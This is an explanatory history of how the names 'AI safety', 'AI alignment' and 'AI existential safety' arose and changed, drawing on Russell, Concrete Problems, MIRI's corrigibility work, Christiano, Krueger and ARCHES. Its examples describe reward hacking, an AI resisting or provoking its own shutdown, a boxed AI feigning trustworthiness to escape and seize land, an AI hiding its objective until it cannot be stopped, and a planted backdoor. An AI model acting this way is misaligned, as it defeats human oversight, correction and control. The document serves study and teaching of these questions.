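Russell and colleagues divided their research priorities into "short-term" and "long-term". The short-term priorities covered economics, such as which jobs would disappear and when; law and ethics, including liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and machine ethics; and computer science for robust AI, under four headings. The long-term priorities used the same four headings for systems that might learn with human-like breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

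| Area of research | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification ("Did I build the system right?") | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets its formal requirements | Proving something about a system that rewrites itself many times over |
| Validity ("Did I build the right system?") | A robot vacuum, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt and cleans it up again | A very capable system takes direct control of its own reward signal |
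| Security | Stopping intruders from manipulating a system | Building a "container" for an AI that might behave badly |
| Control | Handing an automated vehicle back to its human driver | Designing a system that doesn't try to avoid being switched off |

The repeated headings present the worry about superintelligence as a continuation of an engineering problem that computer scientists already recognised. This argument is fairly persuasive for validity, because the vacuum and the superintelligence go wrong in much the same way, by satisfying the instruction as written while defeating its purpose. It is weaker for security, because keeping a criminal out of a computer is different from containing a machine that may be cleverer than its guards. Russell and colleagues themselves wrote that very capable systems would pose "distinctive" security problems.

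Krueger (2026) later criticized this vocabulary in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. David Krueger is a machine-learning researcher who belongs to the community worried about extinction and was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute. His main complaint is that "long-term safety" implied that existential risk was far off, which never seemed right to him and seems less so now. He also objects that "short-term safety" grouped research on fairness and accountability with work on preventing self-driving car crashes, though the two fields were almost entirely separate.

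The first complaint applies more to the label than to the document. Russell and colleagues gave no dates. They argued only that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would not arrive in the foreseeable future, and they pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. But most people who heard "long-term safety" had not read this argument and would naturally assume that the problem could wait. As for the second complaint, the priorities listed law and ethics under a separate heading from robustness, and grouped the two only because both were "short-term".

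### "Accidents"

The research priorities listed topics but did not define AI safety. Machine-learning researchers came to use a definition that depended on the word "accident".

People had used the word "accident" about AI before, usually to mean large-scale harm. In a 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a novel by the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, Marvin Minsky warned that the more freedom people give their servants in choosing how to carry out a wish, the more they expose themselves to "accidents and incidents". He gave the sorcerer's apprentice as an example. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price reported that Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, felt more likely to die from "an AI accident" than from cancer or heart disease.

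*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real AI system badly. Three of the six researchers who wrote it worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The definition sets no lower or upper limit on the harm, so it covers a robot that breaks a vase and would also cover a superintelligence that destroyed humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal.

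"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorted accidents by what the designer got wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. In two of its five problems, the designer gives the robot the wrong objective. In *negative side effects*, the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and its objective doesn't account for the vase. In *reward hacking*, the robot scores well without doing the job. For example, if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras.

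In the third problem, *scalable oversight*, the designer knows what the robot should do but finds it impractical to check its work very often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones in case somebody comes back for them. It can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything, so it has to do the right thing with limited information. The remaining two problems arise even when the objective is correct, because the robot has to learn. *Safe exploration* means trying mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* means coping with surroundings unlike those the robot trained in, such as when a robot that learned to clean offices starts work in a factory.

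The problems are harder than the examples suggest. One obvious remedy for side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. But a robot that loses points whenever the room differs from its original state will also try to stop other people from changing the room. A designer could instead compare the results of the robot's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing would mean dropping it. Amodei and colleagues went through several such proposals, explained the flaw in each, and suggested experiments. One experiment, which didn't involve a robot, was to train a speech recogniser whose confidence would fall when it was likely to be wrong, because the systems of the time were usually overconfident when they made mistakes on noisy or accented speech.

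This was very different from asking whether friendly AI was possible, because a doctoral student could start on the speech recogniser the next week. Five years earlier, Yampolskiy had called for scientists to run experiments on limited AI systems, but Amodei and colleagues described such experiments in terms that machine-learning researchers already used.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also dropped the division between short-term and long-term problems. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" had used a vacuum that dumps dirt and collects it again as a short-term example, and a machine that seizes control of its own reward signal as a long-term one. In "Concrete Problems", both would count as reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues called a generalisation of "wireheading", an older term for an agent stimulating its own reward directly.

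#### What the paper left out

Superintelligence was one of two large subjects that Amodei and colleagues set aside. They observed that most public discussion of accidents had been about extreme scenarios, but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and they thought invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI in a "futurist community" whose work was more philosophical than theirs. They still wrote in the conclusion that the risk of larger accidents was hard to gauge, but that it was prudent to develop an approach that would still apply as systems grew more powerful.

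The other subject was harm that they did not count as accidental. Near the end they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems, and said they strongly supported work on them. Some of these problems are clearly different from accidents because somebody intends the harm. If a criminal fools a face-recognition system, that is a security failure, and if a criminal trains an AI to break into websites, that is abuse.

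Fairness is harder to exclude. Suppose a company wants a program that picks good job candidates, but the program marks women down because it learned from biased records. This fits the paper's definition of an accident, since the system did something harmful that its designer neither wanted nor expected, and it is arguably a plain case of learning from bad data. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the topics on their list overlapped with accidents, but they didn't explain why they put fairness on that list instead of among the five problems. The most likely reason is that other researchers were already working on it under another name.

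The paper's introduction also suggests where machine-learning researchers got the name. Amodei and colleagues wrote that reducing accident risk was "often referred to as 'AI safety' in public discussions". They cited a paper on containing AGI that Yampolskiy had co-written, but they didn't credit him or anyone else with the phrase, which they treated as already in general use. They also noted that computer scientists had raised the subject themselves more than 20 years before, when Weld and Etzioni suggested formalising Asimov's law that robots must not harm people.

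#### For and against the accident view

The strength of this view is that people can accept it without agreeing about superintelligence. Someone who expects only small accidents and someone who expects a catastrophic one can both work on reward hacking. For this reason, around 2017 some people in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, urged their colleagues to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". In their circles "AI risk" had come to mean the risk of a catastrophic accident, although the words cover any danger from AI. Sceptics who did worry about smaller accidents therefore ended up arguing against "AI risk". Saying "accidents" also made it clear to newcomers that nobody was predicting a malevolent robot.

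Others in the movement disliked the idea. They objected that a researcher who agrees that accidents are bad may be thinking of self-driving cars, so counting that agreement as support for work on AGI would be misleading. Computer science departments might also relabel their existing work to attract money, as chemists had done with nanotechnology, and the word "accident" could make a catastrophe sound minor. These objections are serious for anyone who wants the name to direct money and attention towards preventing extinction. They matter much less if the same research prevents accidents of every size, but nobody could show that in 2016 because the machines that might cause the largest accidents did not exist.

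### Later agendas

Later machine-learning researchers kept the approach but changed what the field covered. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defined ML (machine learning) safety as research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe events. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both this paper and the 2016 one. The 2021 paper divided ML safety into four problems. Robustness means withstanding unusual situations and deliberate attacks, and monitoring means spotting hazards, including malicious use. Alignment means building models that pursue hard-to-specify human values. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce wider risks to how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

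In 2016 the risk that a criminal might trick or misuse an AI was treated as a problem related to safety, but Hendrycks and colleagues later included it in safety itself. One of their examples was a face-recognition system guarding a building, with a flaw deliberately planted by an attacker so that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. They also wrote about competitive pressure on companies, using the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing took shortcuts to keep up with a rival, and two crashes killed 346 people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also compares the 2016 agenda with Hendrycks and colleagues' later one, and describes the later one as giving "safety" a wider scope because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

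The older meaning remained in use. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls "Concrete Problems" a landmark and repeats its five problems, but defines AI safety as a field that "focuses on long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI", a definition Amodei and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

### Was the name chosen for respectability?

Krueger's explanation is less flattering. He thinks people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to try to make concern about extinction legitimate by broadening the subject to include "making self-driving cars not crash", and he gives "Concrete Problems" as an example. He was close to these events, and Amodei and colleagues thanked him for detailed feedback on their paper. But he offers this as his own reading, about ten years later, and cites no statement of anyone's intentions.

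The date is doubtful. Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser had both been using "AI safety" for several years by 2015, and that January CSER used it for the people most worried about superintelligence. So the community did not need to adopt the name. The name's scope did change in 2015 and 2016, and Krueger may well have meant this.

There is better evidence for the motive, since the people involved were plainly concerned about reputation. MIRI had openly chosen a vague name in 2013 because researchers found narrow ones awkward. Russell and colleagues complained that people had called their agenda "anti-AI". The Future of Life Institute announced its grants in the week a new *Terminator* film came out, and Tegmark told the press that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues". Amodei and colleagues avoided extreme scenarios partly because critics had found such discussions imprecise.

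It is less clear that they relied on the word "safety" to improve it. The open letter was the most important appeal to mainstream researchers, so it was the obvious place to use "AI safety" if they thought of that as the respectable name. The letter left out "safety" and used "robust and beneficial" instead. Musk turned this into "AI safety" a few days later.

The breadth of "Concrete Problems" also has a more innocent explanation. The paper describes work on practical problems as likely to be useful against many risks, "both short- and long-term". Anyone who believed this had a scientific reason to study the cleaning robot and the superintelligence together, whatever it did for anyone's reputation. Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, who both worked on the paper, knew the worries about superintelligence well. Both had been in Puerto Rico, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano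 while he worked on the paper. These facts show a connection between the communities, but not why six people chose the title. They could have believed that a broad definition was correct and also been glad that it sounded respectable.

Researchers rarely state that kind of motive in a published paper, so its absence from the documents of 2015 and 2016 is only weak evidence that nobody had it. Private letters or drafts might settle the matter. Until someone produces them, Krueger's account plausibly describes what some people wanted, but is probably too simple to explain how the name spread.

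## AI alignment as a rival name

While machine-learning researchers were extending "AI safety" to cover cleaning robots, people who worried about superintelligence were adopting the name "AI alignment", which roughly means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Its supporters thought it described the problem better than "safety" did.

Yudkowsky complained that "AI safety" made the work sound like an extra. On Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, he pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because keeping a bridge from falling down is part of building it. He thought the same was true of pointing a machine in the right direction. He also disliked Bostrom's name, "the control problem", because it made it sound as if the machine were already heading the wrong way and somebody had to force it back.

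The comparison with bridges works well for a machine with the wrong goals but less well for misuse, because an invading army can use a sound bridge as easily as commuters can.

*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* gives another reason for preferring "alignment". People hear "AI safety" and assume that a "useless-but-safe" AGI would count as success, or that nobody may ever take a risk. The writer wanted an AGI that did a great deal of good, and safety was only one part of that. But the post also says that "alignment" was losing its meaning too, and that the writer might soon need a new word.

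### Russell's phrase and MIRI's

Stuart Russell brought the word into wider use in November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge for a discussion called "the myth of AI". The Future of Humanity Institute reprinted much of his comment. Russell worried that machines would make very good decisions by the wrong standard. A designer gives the machine a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and the machine looks for the outcome with the highest score. But the formula may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", which are hard to define.

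He explained why a small omission can do a lot of damage. If the formula leaves out some of the variables that affect the outcome, the machine will often push those variables to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score. A traffic system scored only on journey times, for example, will allow any amount of noise and smoke to save a second.

Russell concluded that researchers should build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He called this "the value alignment problem" and wrote that researchers would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent systems that work among people. In another answer for Edge in 2015, he gave domestic robots and self-driving cars as examples. He suggested that a machine could learn what people value by watching what they do, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

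Shapiro and Shachter used the term "value alignment" before Russell did, in a 2002 paper for an AAAI conference. Hardly anyone cited the paper, and Russell may never have seen it.

MIRI was looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI" at about the same time. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, later recalled that Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute. MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. These dates fit Bensinger's recollection well, but MIRI could also have picked up the word from Russell's published comment, which is the explanation given in at least one later reconstruction on LessWrong.

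MIRI first used the term prominently on 23 December 2014, when *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", a document by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, reproduces the document's definition, under which a smarter-than-human system is "aligned with human interests" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals".

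Yudkowsky and Soares give a different account in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a 2014 paper of theirs introduced the term "AI alignment problem" for what they had previously called the friendly AI problem. The paper is *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), and its text doesn't support the claim. The version for a January 2015 workshop contains the word "aligned" twice, both in passing, and never mentions an "alignment problem". The timing also fits poorly, because MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced "Corrigibility" on 18 October, five days before the draft that still said "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky and Soares may be thinking of the research agenda, which came out that winter and had "Aligning" in its title.

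The exact phrase "AI alignment" came a little later. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates it to about 2016, in work by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others at or near MIRI. Russell himself switched to writing about "provably beneficial AI", and the subtitle of his 2019 book returned to "the problem of control".

### Why MIRI dropped "value"

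MIRI shortened Russell's phrase "value alignment" to "alignment". According to Bensinger, the institute had always meant "Friendly AI" to cover the full technical problem of making powerful systems safe and possible to direct, but the word "Friendly" made people think the only difficulty was giving the machine the right values. MIRI wanted a blander term, and "value alignment" would have caused the same misunderstanding.

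The agenda's contents page supports his account. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists six research topics, and only one is how a machine could learn values. Four are about making an agent reliable at all, including how it should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't yet worked out. The last is error tolerance, or how to build an agent that lets people fix its mistakes.

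"Corrigibility" shows why error tolerance is a separate problem from values. Soares and colleagues imagined an AI with a shutdown button. The AI has its normal goals until somebody presses the button, and then its goal is to shut down. If shutting down scores too low, the AI has a reason to stop people from reaching the button, but if it scores too high, the AI has a reason to frighten them into pressing it. They therefore tried adding a correction so that the AI expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button.

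The correction removes these incentives but creates a strange new one. Suppose the AI will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points. But the correction makes it score each plan by the points it expects given that the button isn't pressed. So it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then always means heads, and the plan scores 10. The AI would shut itself down whenever the outcome was bad, and a more capable one might do something destructive to make people shut it down.

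In this example, a programmer who chose the AI's normal goals perfectly would still get the arm. It would be odd to call this a problem of *value* alignment, but it was clearly part of what MIRI was working on.

The paper also makes a good argument against the word "control". Nobody would fix a toaster design that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Soares and colleagues thought it equally unwise to build a machine that would resist its makers and then restrain it.

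But dropping "value" made the term less specific. Alignment is a relation between two things, as Jha and colleagues point out, so anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align and with what. The word "value" had specified, at least vaguely, what AI should be aligned with. Without it, people soon gave different answers.

### A broad meaning and a narrow one

Yudkowsky's Arbital page, which dates from January 2017 at the latest, uses "AI alignment" in the broad sense, for the whole subject of how to develop advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes in the world. He included the debate over how quickly an AI might gain capability, which is a forecasting question and has little to do with anyone's goals.

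Christiano called the problem "AI control", after Bostrom, until Bensinger and others at MIRI objected to the term in an email discussion in 2017. On 7 April 2018 he set out the narrow meaning of "alignment" in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), writing that an AI *A* is aligned with an operator *H* when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned, because "aligned" describes only motives.

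Christiano gave the example of an AI that buys apples on a shopping trip because it believes *H* likes them, but *H* prefers oranges. He called this aligned behaviour because the AI was trying to do "what *H* wants" and was wrong about what that was.

The difference between the two meanings is clearer when the stakes are higher. Suppose a government asks an AI to save the country's wheat from a fungus. The AI sincerely tries to help. It consults farmers, reads the research and releases a microbe that it expects to kill only the fungus. But the research is wrong, the microbe kills the wheat, and there is a famine. In Christiano's sense, the AI was aligned throughout but lacked knowledge. In Yudkowsky's sense, the famine is a failure of alignment because running the AI had a terrible outcome.

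Suppose that a second AI wants to escape and seize the country's farmland. Engineers have locked it in a secure computer, or box, where it designs an excellent fungicide to earn their trust. This AI is misaligned in Christiano's sense. He explicitly left secure boxes out of alignment research, although they are part of Bostrom's control problem. In the broad sense, the engineers who built the box were working on alignment, because the box is why the outcome was good.

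Christiano preferred the narrow meaning because he thought the questions it leaves out were much less urgent and would need quite different methods. Rohin Shah, who started a newsletter on alignment research that same month, supported him. Shah divided the task into getting an AI to try to help (motivation) and making it good at helping (competence). He thought an AI with good motives would make mistakes but was much less likely to cause human extinction.

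That seems right for apples, but the famine shows that it isn't right for every mistake. Christiano himself lists a worse error that an aligned AI could make, which is building an *unaligned* AI while trying to build an aligned one. The first AI's good motives wouldn't necessarily protect anyone from the second. Shah acknowledged this exception.

Christiano also called his definition "extremely imprecise". It is hard to say what a machine is trying to do, and this may differ from what it was trained for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people are not trying to have as many as possible. He thought "what *H* wants" was an even more difficult phrase, and that working out what it means was part of the problem.

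### The dispute over which meaning should win

The narrow definition of "alignment" started a dispute on the forums that lasted for years. Wei Dai, one of the definition's main critics, argued that MIRI had used the word in the broad sense first and that the earlier meaning should have priority. MIRI had apparently replaced the name "Friendly AI" with "AI alignment", and "Friendly AI" had included the question of what people really value.

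Wei Dai also worried that if Christiano called alignment the most urgent problem, listeners might think he meant alignment in the broader sense. Christiano's definition excluded two problems that Wei Dai considered urgent. One was helping people understand their own values. The other was protecting those values, which an AI could damage unintentionally, for instance by inventing something more addictive than video games or a moral argument that is persuasive but wrong. A researcher who used Christiano's definition would seem to agree that these problems could wait.

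Christiano conceded part of this. He wrote that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most, and that he shouldn't have given urgency as a reason for his. But he thought the broad meaning was useless. Better predictions usually lead to better outcomes, so it would count nearly all work on making AI more capable as alignment research. It would also include AI ethics, for anyone who thinks ethics research improves the future. Almost all researchers believe their work does some good, so they could all call it alignment. He added that people who defined the word so loosely could hardly complain when others stretched it.

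The documents don't clearly support either of their claims to priority. Christiano argued that the 2014 definition, "reliably pursues beneficial goals", was basically his own. It does concern an AI's goals, and it is much narrower than "good outcomes". But it requires those goals to be *beneficial*, and one of the agenda's three challenges was to specify beneficial goals formally. Christiano had set aside the problem of "figuring out which thing is right". MIRI's first meaning was therefore somewhere between Christiano's and "good outcomes". Christiano has the better case on whether the word is useful, because a name that fits nearly everyone's work doesn't help a funder or a student decide what to look for.

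The compromise was to add an adjective to "alignment". In a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said he meant "intent alignment", the property that an AI is trying to do what you want. Bensinger paired this with "outcome alignment" for the broad meaning. He had given up on getting everyone to agree about "AI alignment" by itself, but he still defended the broad idea because he thought researchers should focus on the outcomes they want, even if no crisp technical concept captures them.

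Another writer proposed, on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, replacing "alignment" with two terms. "Aimability" would be the technical task of getting an AI to do what its developer, owner or user intends, good or bad. "Goalcraft" would be the study of which goals would have the best results. He had run Twitter polls in which people divided about evenly between these two meanings of "alignment". He compared using one word for both to treating the engineers who design car engines and the programmers who write navigation software as a single field devoted to good cars.

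He worried more that goalcraft would be neglected than that the terminology was untidy. He thought almost all technical "alignment" work was about aimability, which offers quick results and publishable papers. Without its own name, he feared, goalcraft would attract few researchers, and someone unscrupulous might end up choosing a superintelligence's goals.

The worry is reasonable, but choosing an AI's goal and aiming the AI at it are harder to separate than the comparison with cars suggests. An engine works the same way wherever the driver is going, whereas the choice of goal affects how hard an AI is to aim. Telling a machine to respect people's wishes is harder than telling it to stack boxes, because someone first has to work out what the wishes are and what respecting them involves. Christiano counted some of that work as part of alignment for this reason.

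### How chatbots changed the word

Meanwhile, the word "alignment" was spreading beyond the people who argued about it. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, took the name in July 2018, and Brian Christian published a popular book called *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020. Krueger wrote in his 2021 thesis, which he quotes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work on existential risk and was also more specific.

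Then companies found a commercial use for alignment. Krueger (2026), in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, describes how this happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's predecessor to the model behind ChatGPT. GPT-3 was a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It could do many useful tasks, but it didn't follow instructions, so users had to write text that it would complete with the answer they wanted. To get the French for "apple", for example, they could type a short list of fruits with their translations, leave the last one blank, and expect GPT-3 to continue with "pomme".

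Reinforcement learning from human feedback changed that. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano, who led OpenAI's language model alignment team until 2021, was one of its main developers. The method produced a model that acted as though it wanted to follow instructions. According to Krueger, technical questions that most AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to their field almost overnight.

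But he argues that the researchers who took up the word changed its meaning. They used "alignment" for getting language models to *do* what people want, whereas he and his colleagues had meant getting them to *want* to do it. A model may fail at a task because it doesn't know how, which has no bearing on what it wants. One example is a passage that Jha and colleagues quote from OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what people want. It says that language models can produce text that is "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful", and infers that they "are not aligned with their users". In Christiano's terms the inference doesn't follow, since an untruthful answer could be an honest mistake.

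The AI that released the microbe would therefore change category again. It was aligned under Christiano's definition because it tried to help, but it would be misaligned in the sense Jha and colleagues draw from this kind of work, because it did the job badly.

Krueger says that people invented "alignment" to name the hard technical problem in preventing extinction. This is a fair description of MIRI's use of the word but not of Russell's, which applied to household robots from the start. The companies' use of the word moved much further from MIRI's December 2014 agenda than from Russell's November 2014 comment.

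Jha and colleagues count three main meanings in the research literature today.

| Meaning | What needs aligning | With what | Example of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | AI behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | A chatbot makes up a fact |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in real use | A moral standard from outside | A recommendation system holds people's attention, as its designers wished, and polarises them |
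| Takeover avoidance | The goals of an AGI or superintelligence | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | An AI hides its real objective until nobody can stop it |

They argue that progress under one of these meanings can be a setback under another. Chatbots that make up fewer facts are better at their tasks and spread less misinformation, which is progress under either of the first two meanings. The same change may be less welcome to someone who fears a takeover, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, would also be better at deceiving its testers unless they take specific precautions.

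This point about risk is persuasive, but it assumes the model is hiding harmful motives. Making a chatbot more accurate is harmless if its motives are. The example mostly shows that "we improved alignment" can mean only that a model became more capable, and that readers can't tell from the sentence whether it does.

*What just happened?*, a post about the past decade of this research, goes further, arguing that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities and helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". It says the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. GPT-3's history partly supports this argument, because the training that made the model follow instructions also made it a product. That doesn't mean the work was only about capability, since getting a system to act on what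 people ask was the problem Christiano had described, at least for a system that posed no great danger.

### "Alignment" and "safety" inside the companies

In everyday use, the companies call a model "aligned" if it does what users want, keeps to ordinary moral norms and doesn't produce harmful content. The last two conditions limit the first. A model that helps a criminal write a convincing scam is doing what its user wants, but its developer has forbidden this, so the company would call the model misaligned and presumably also unsafe.

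Working definitions of misalignment have become more exact for AI systems that act on their own. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, both published definitions in 2026 that classify unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm. Under these definitions, an AI agent that reads a private file without permission is misaligned even if no harm results.

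Under these definitions, misalignment is a departure from what somebody intended, while safety depends on whether people get hurt. An agent can be misaligned but harmless, like the one that read the file, or aligned but dangerous, if the person giving the orders means harm and nobody has set other limits. The definitions resemble Christiano's in referring to intentions, but they are about what the AI *does*, since nobody can directly observe what it is trying to do. Even Krueger, who insists that alignment concerns only what an AI wants, at one point describes "intent alignment" as "the AI behaves as intended".

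*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* favours leaving harm out of the definition of misalignment. If bad results alone can make behaviour misaligned, people can decide afterwards what the AI should have been aiming at, and it is unclear how long they should wait before judging. For example, people might judge a microbe that killed wheat differently ten years later if it turned out to have wiped out a fungus for good. The paper recommends that developers set the target in advance and judge the AI against it.

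Outside the companies, researchers mostly treat alignment as part of AI safety. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, calls it a leading strand of safety research. It finds that the literature rarely examines what human values are or whose values a machine should follow, the question that the term "goalcraft" was meant to draw attention to. AAAI gave alignment a special track at its 2026 conference. The organisers at least had this question in mind, since their call for papers, which Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces, asks how to model "a diverse set of human preferences".

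Some people in the field now use the two names to distance themselves from each other. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. In 2015 "safety" could also mean preventing car crashes, while "alignment" was associated with people who feared extinction. "Alignment" became the more respectable name once it had come to describe ordinary work on commercial products.

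Krueger thinks "alignment" is now a dangerous word because the confusions around it all make the situation look better than it is. One is between an AI that is aligned and an AI that people have good reason to believe is aligned. Developers train a language model by trial and error instead of writing its goals into it, and afterwards they can't easily tell what goals it has learned. He argues that when a company says its model is aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to the company.

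He also objects to treating "solving alignment" as equivalent to preventing a catastrophe. An AI might faithfully serve a company that cares about profit and not about people, or help a small group seize power, and still be aligned in Christiano's sense. Hibbard raised much the same objection to Friendly AI in 2003, when he warned that the owners of the largest computers would choose the machines' values. A broad enough definition of alignment would include this problem, as Yudkowsky's did, but AI companies adopted a narrower one.

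## AI existential safety and the attempt to narrow the name

By 2020, when people who worked on preventing human extinction said "AI safety", listeners could think they meant things like brakes and sensors. Andrew Critch, a mathematician at Stuart Russell's research centre in Berkeley who had earlier worked at MIRI, thought his own community was partly responsible for the confusion. In a September 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said that people who cared about extinction had been using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He had often heard them say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety". Critch disagreed, asking what would count as AI safety if keeping AI-driven cars from crashing did not.

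Critch wasn't sure the euphemism had originally been a mistake, because computer scientists hardly discussed the bad effects of their work until about 2018. He objected to keeping it after they had started discussing them.

David Krueger describes the same confusion in a story about Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, who called himself a researcher in AI safety without adding the word "existential". The extra word would have been unnecessary in January 2015, when CSER used "AI safety researchers" for people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Krueger calls this change dilution, and says that people popularised "AI existential safety" (which he shortens to "AI x-safety") to fight it. This is only Krueger's account, and Gal may have had other reasons for avoiding the longer name. But the story suggests that the longer name was useful, because it showed a difference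 between two colleagues that "AI safety" had hidden.

To show how far the subject had moved from extinction, Critch suggested reading "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while pretending that existential risk is a ridiculous idea. The paper makes perfect sense read this way. He considered this a good property for that paper, but he wanted to write one that would make no sense under that assumption.

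### Extinction in the literal sense

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report of about a hundred pages, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined 29 technical research directions and asked how each might help prevent human extinction. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

Bostrom had counted a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Critch and Krueger counted only extinction, because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. Critch explained in the interview that computer scientists are "allergic" to vague terms, and that whether humans still exist is about as clear a question as one can ask. He preferred "societal scale risk" for the other enormous dangers, so that people trying to prevent an everlasting dictatorship wouldn't split over whether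 it was worse than extinction.

The report also avoids relying on superintelligence. Critch and Krueger introduced the word "prepotent" for an AI technology whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try. A prepotent technology need not be generally more intelligent than people. A virus can kill a much larger organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and a machine that used up the Earth's resources quickly enough could be just as hard to stop.

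They called a prepotent AI "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment. They expected prepotent AI to usually be misaligned unless developers worked hard to avoid it, because most large changes to the planet would be worse for people than for machines. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines can operate on Mars or under the sea.

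Critch and Krueger thought that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. Work on making those systems safe could still help later if the methods also worked on more powerful ones, but it could give people false confidence if they didn't. Fairness and accountability, which researchers usually treat as AI ethics, might also become important to human survival once AI had enough influence over the world, much as badly governed institutions can endanger the public now. Existential safety is therefore a narrow goal, but research well outside what people call safety may contribute to it.

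### Why alignment might not be enough

Critch and Krueger used "alignment" for getting an AI to behave in accordance with the values of another party, such as a person or an institution. Most of the research they reviewed dealt with one person and one AI, but they doubted that the world would stay that simple for long. If one person can get a powerful AI to do what they want, other people will want some control over it, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will build their own.

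Harm can then occur even though every system does what its owner wants. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms run by competing investors contributed to a sudden stock market crash. Critch and Krueger also imagined companies that run without people, first in finance and manufacturing and later in mining and oil drilling. If such companies could supply one another with everything they needed, people would have nothing to offer them in trade, and the companies' waste could make the Earth uninhabitable. No single developer would have built a system to do this. In the interview, Critch compared it to air pollution, where each driver gets to work on time and suffers only a tiny share of the damage from their own exhaust.

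In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a post from November 2020, Critch also calculated how sure we would need to be that a type of AI operation is safe if it happens a million times and must never lead to extinction. To be even 55% sure that all million operations are safe, we would need to be about 99.99994% sure of each, since 0.9999994 to the millionth power is roughly 0.55. This assumes that the operations fail independently. Copies of one model would probably tend to fail together, which would make the requirement for each operation less strict, but testing a system a few thousand times would still fall far short of showing that it had been met.

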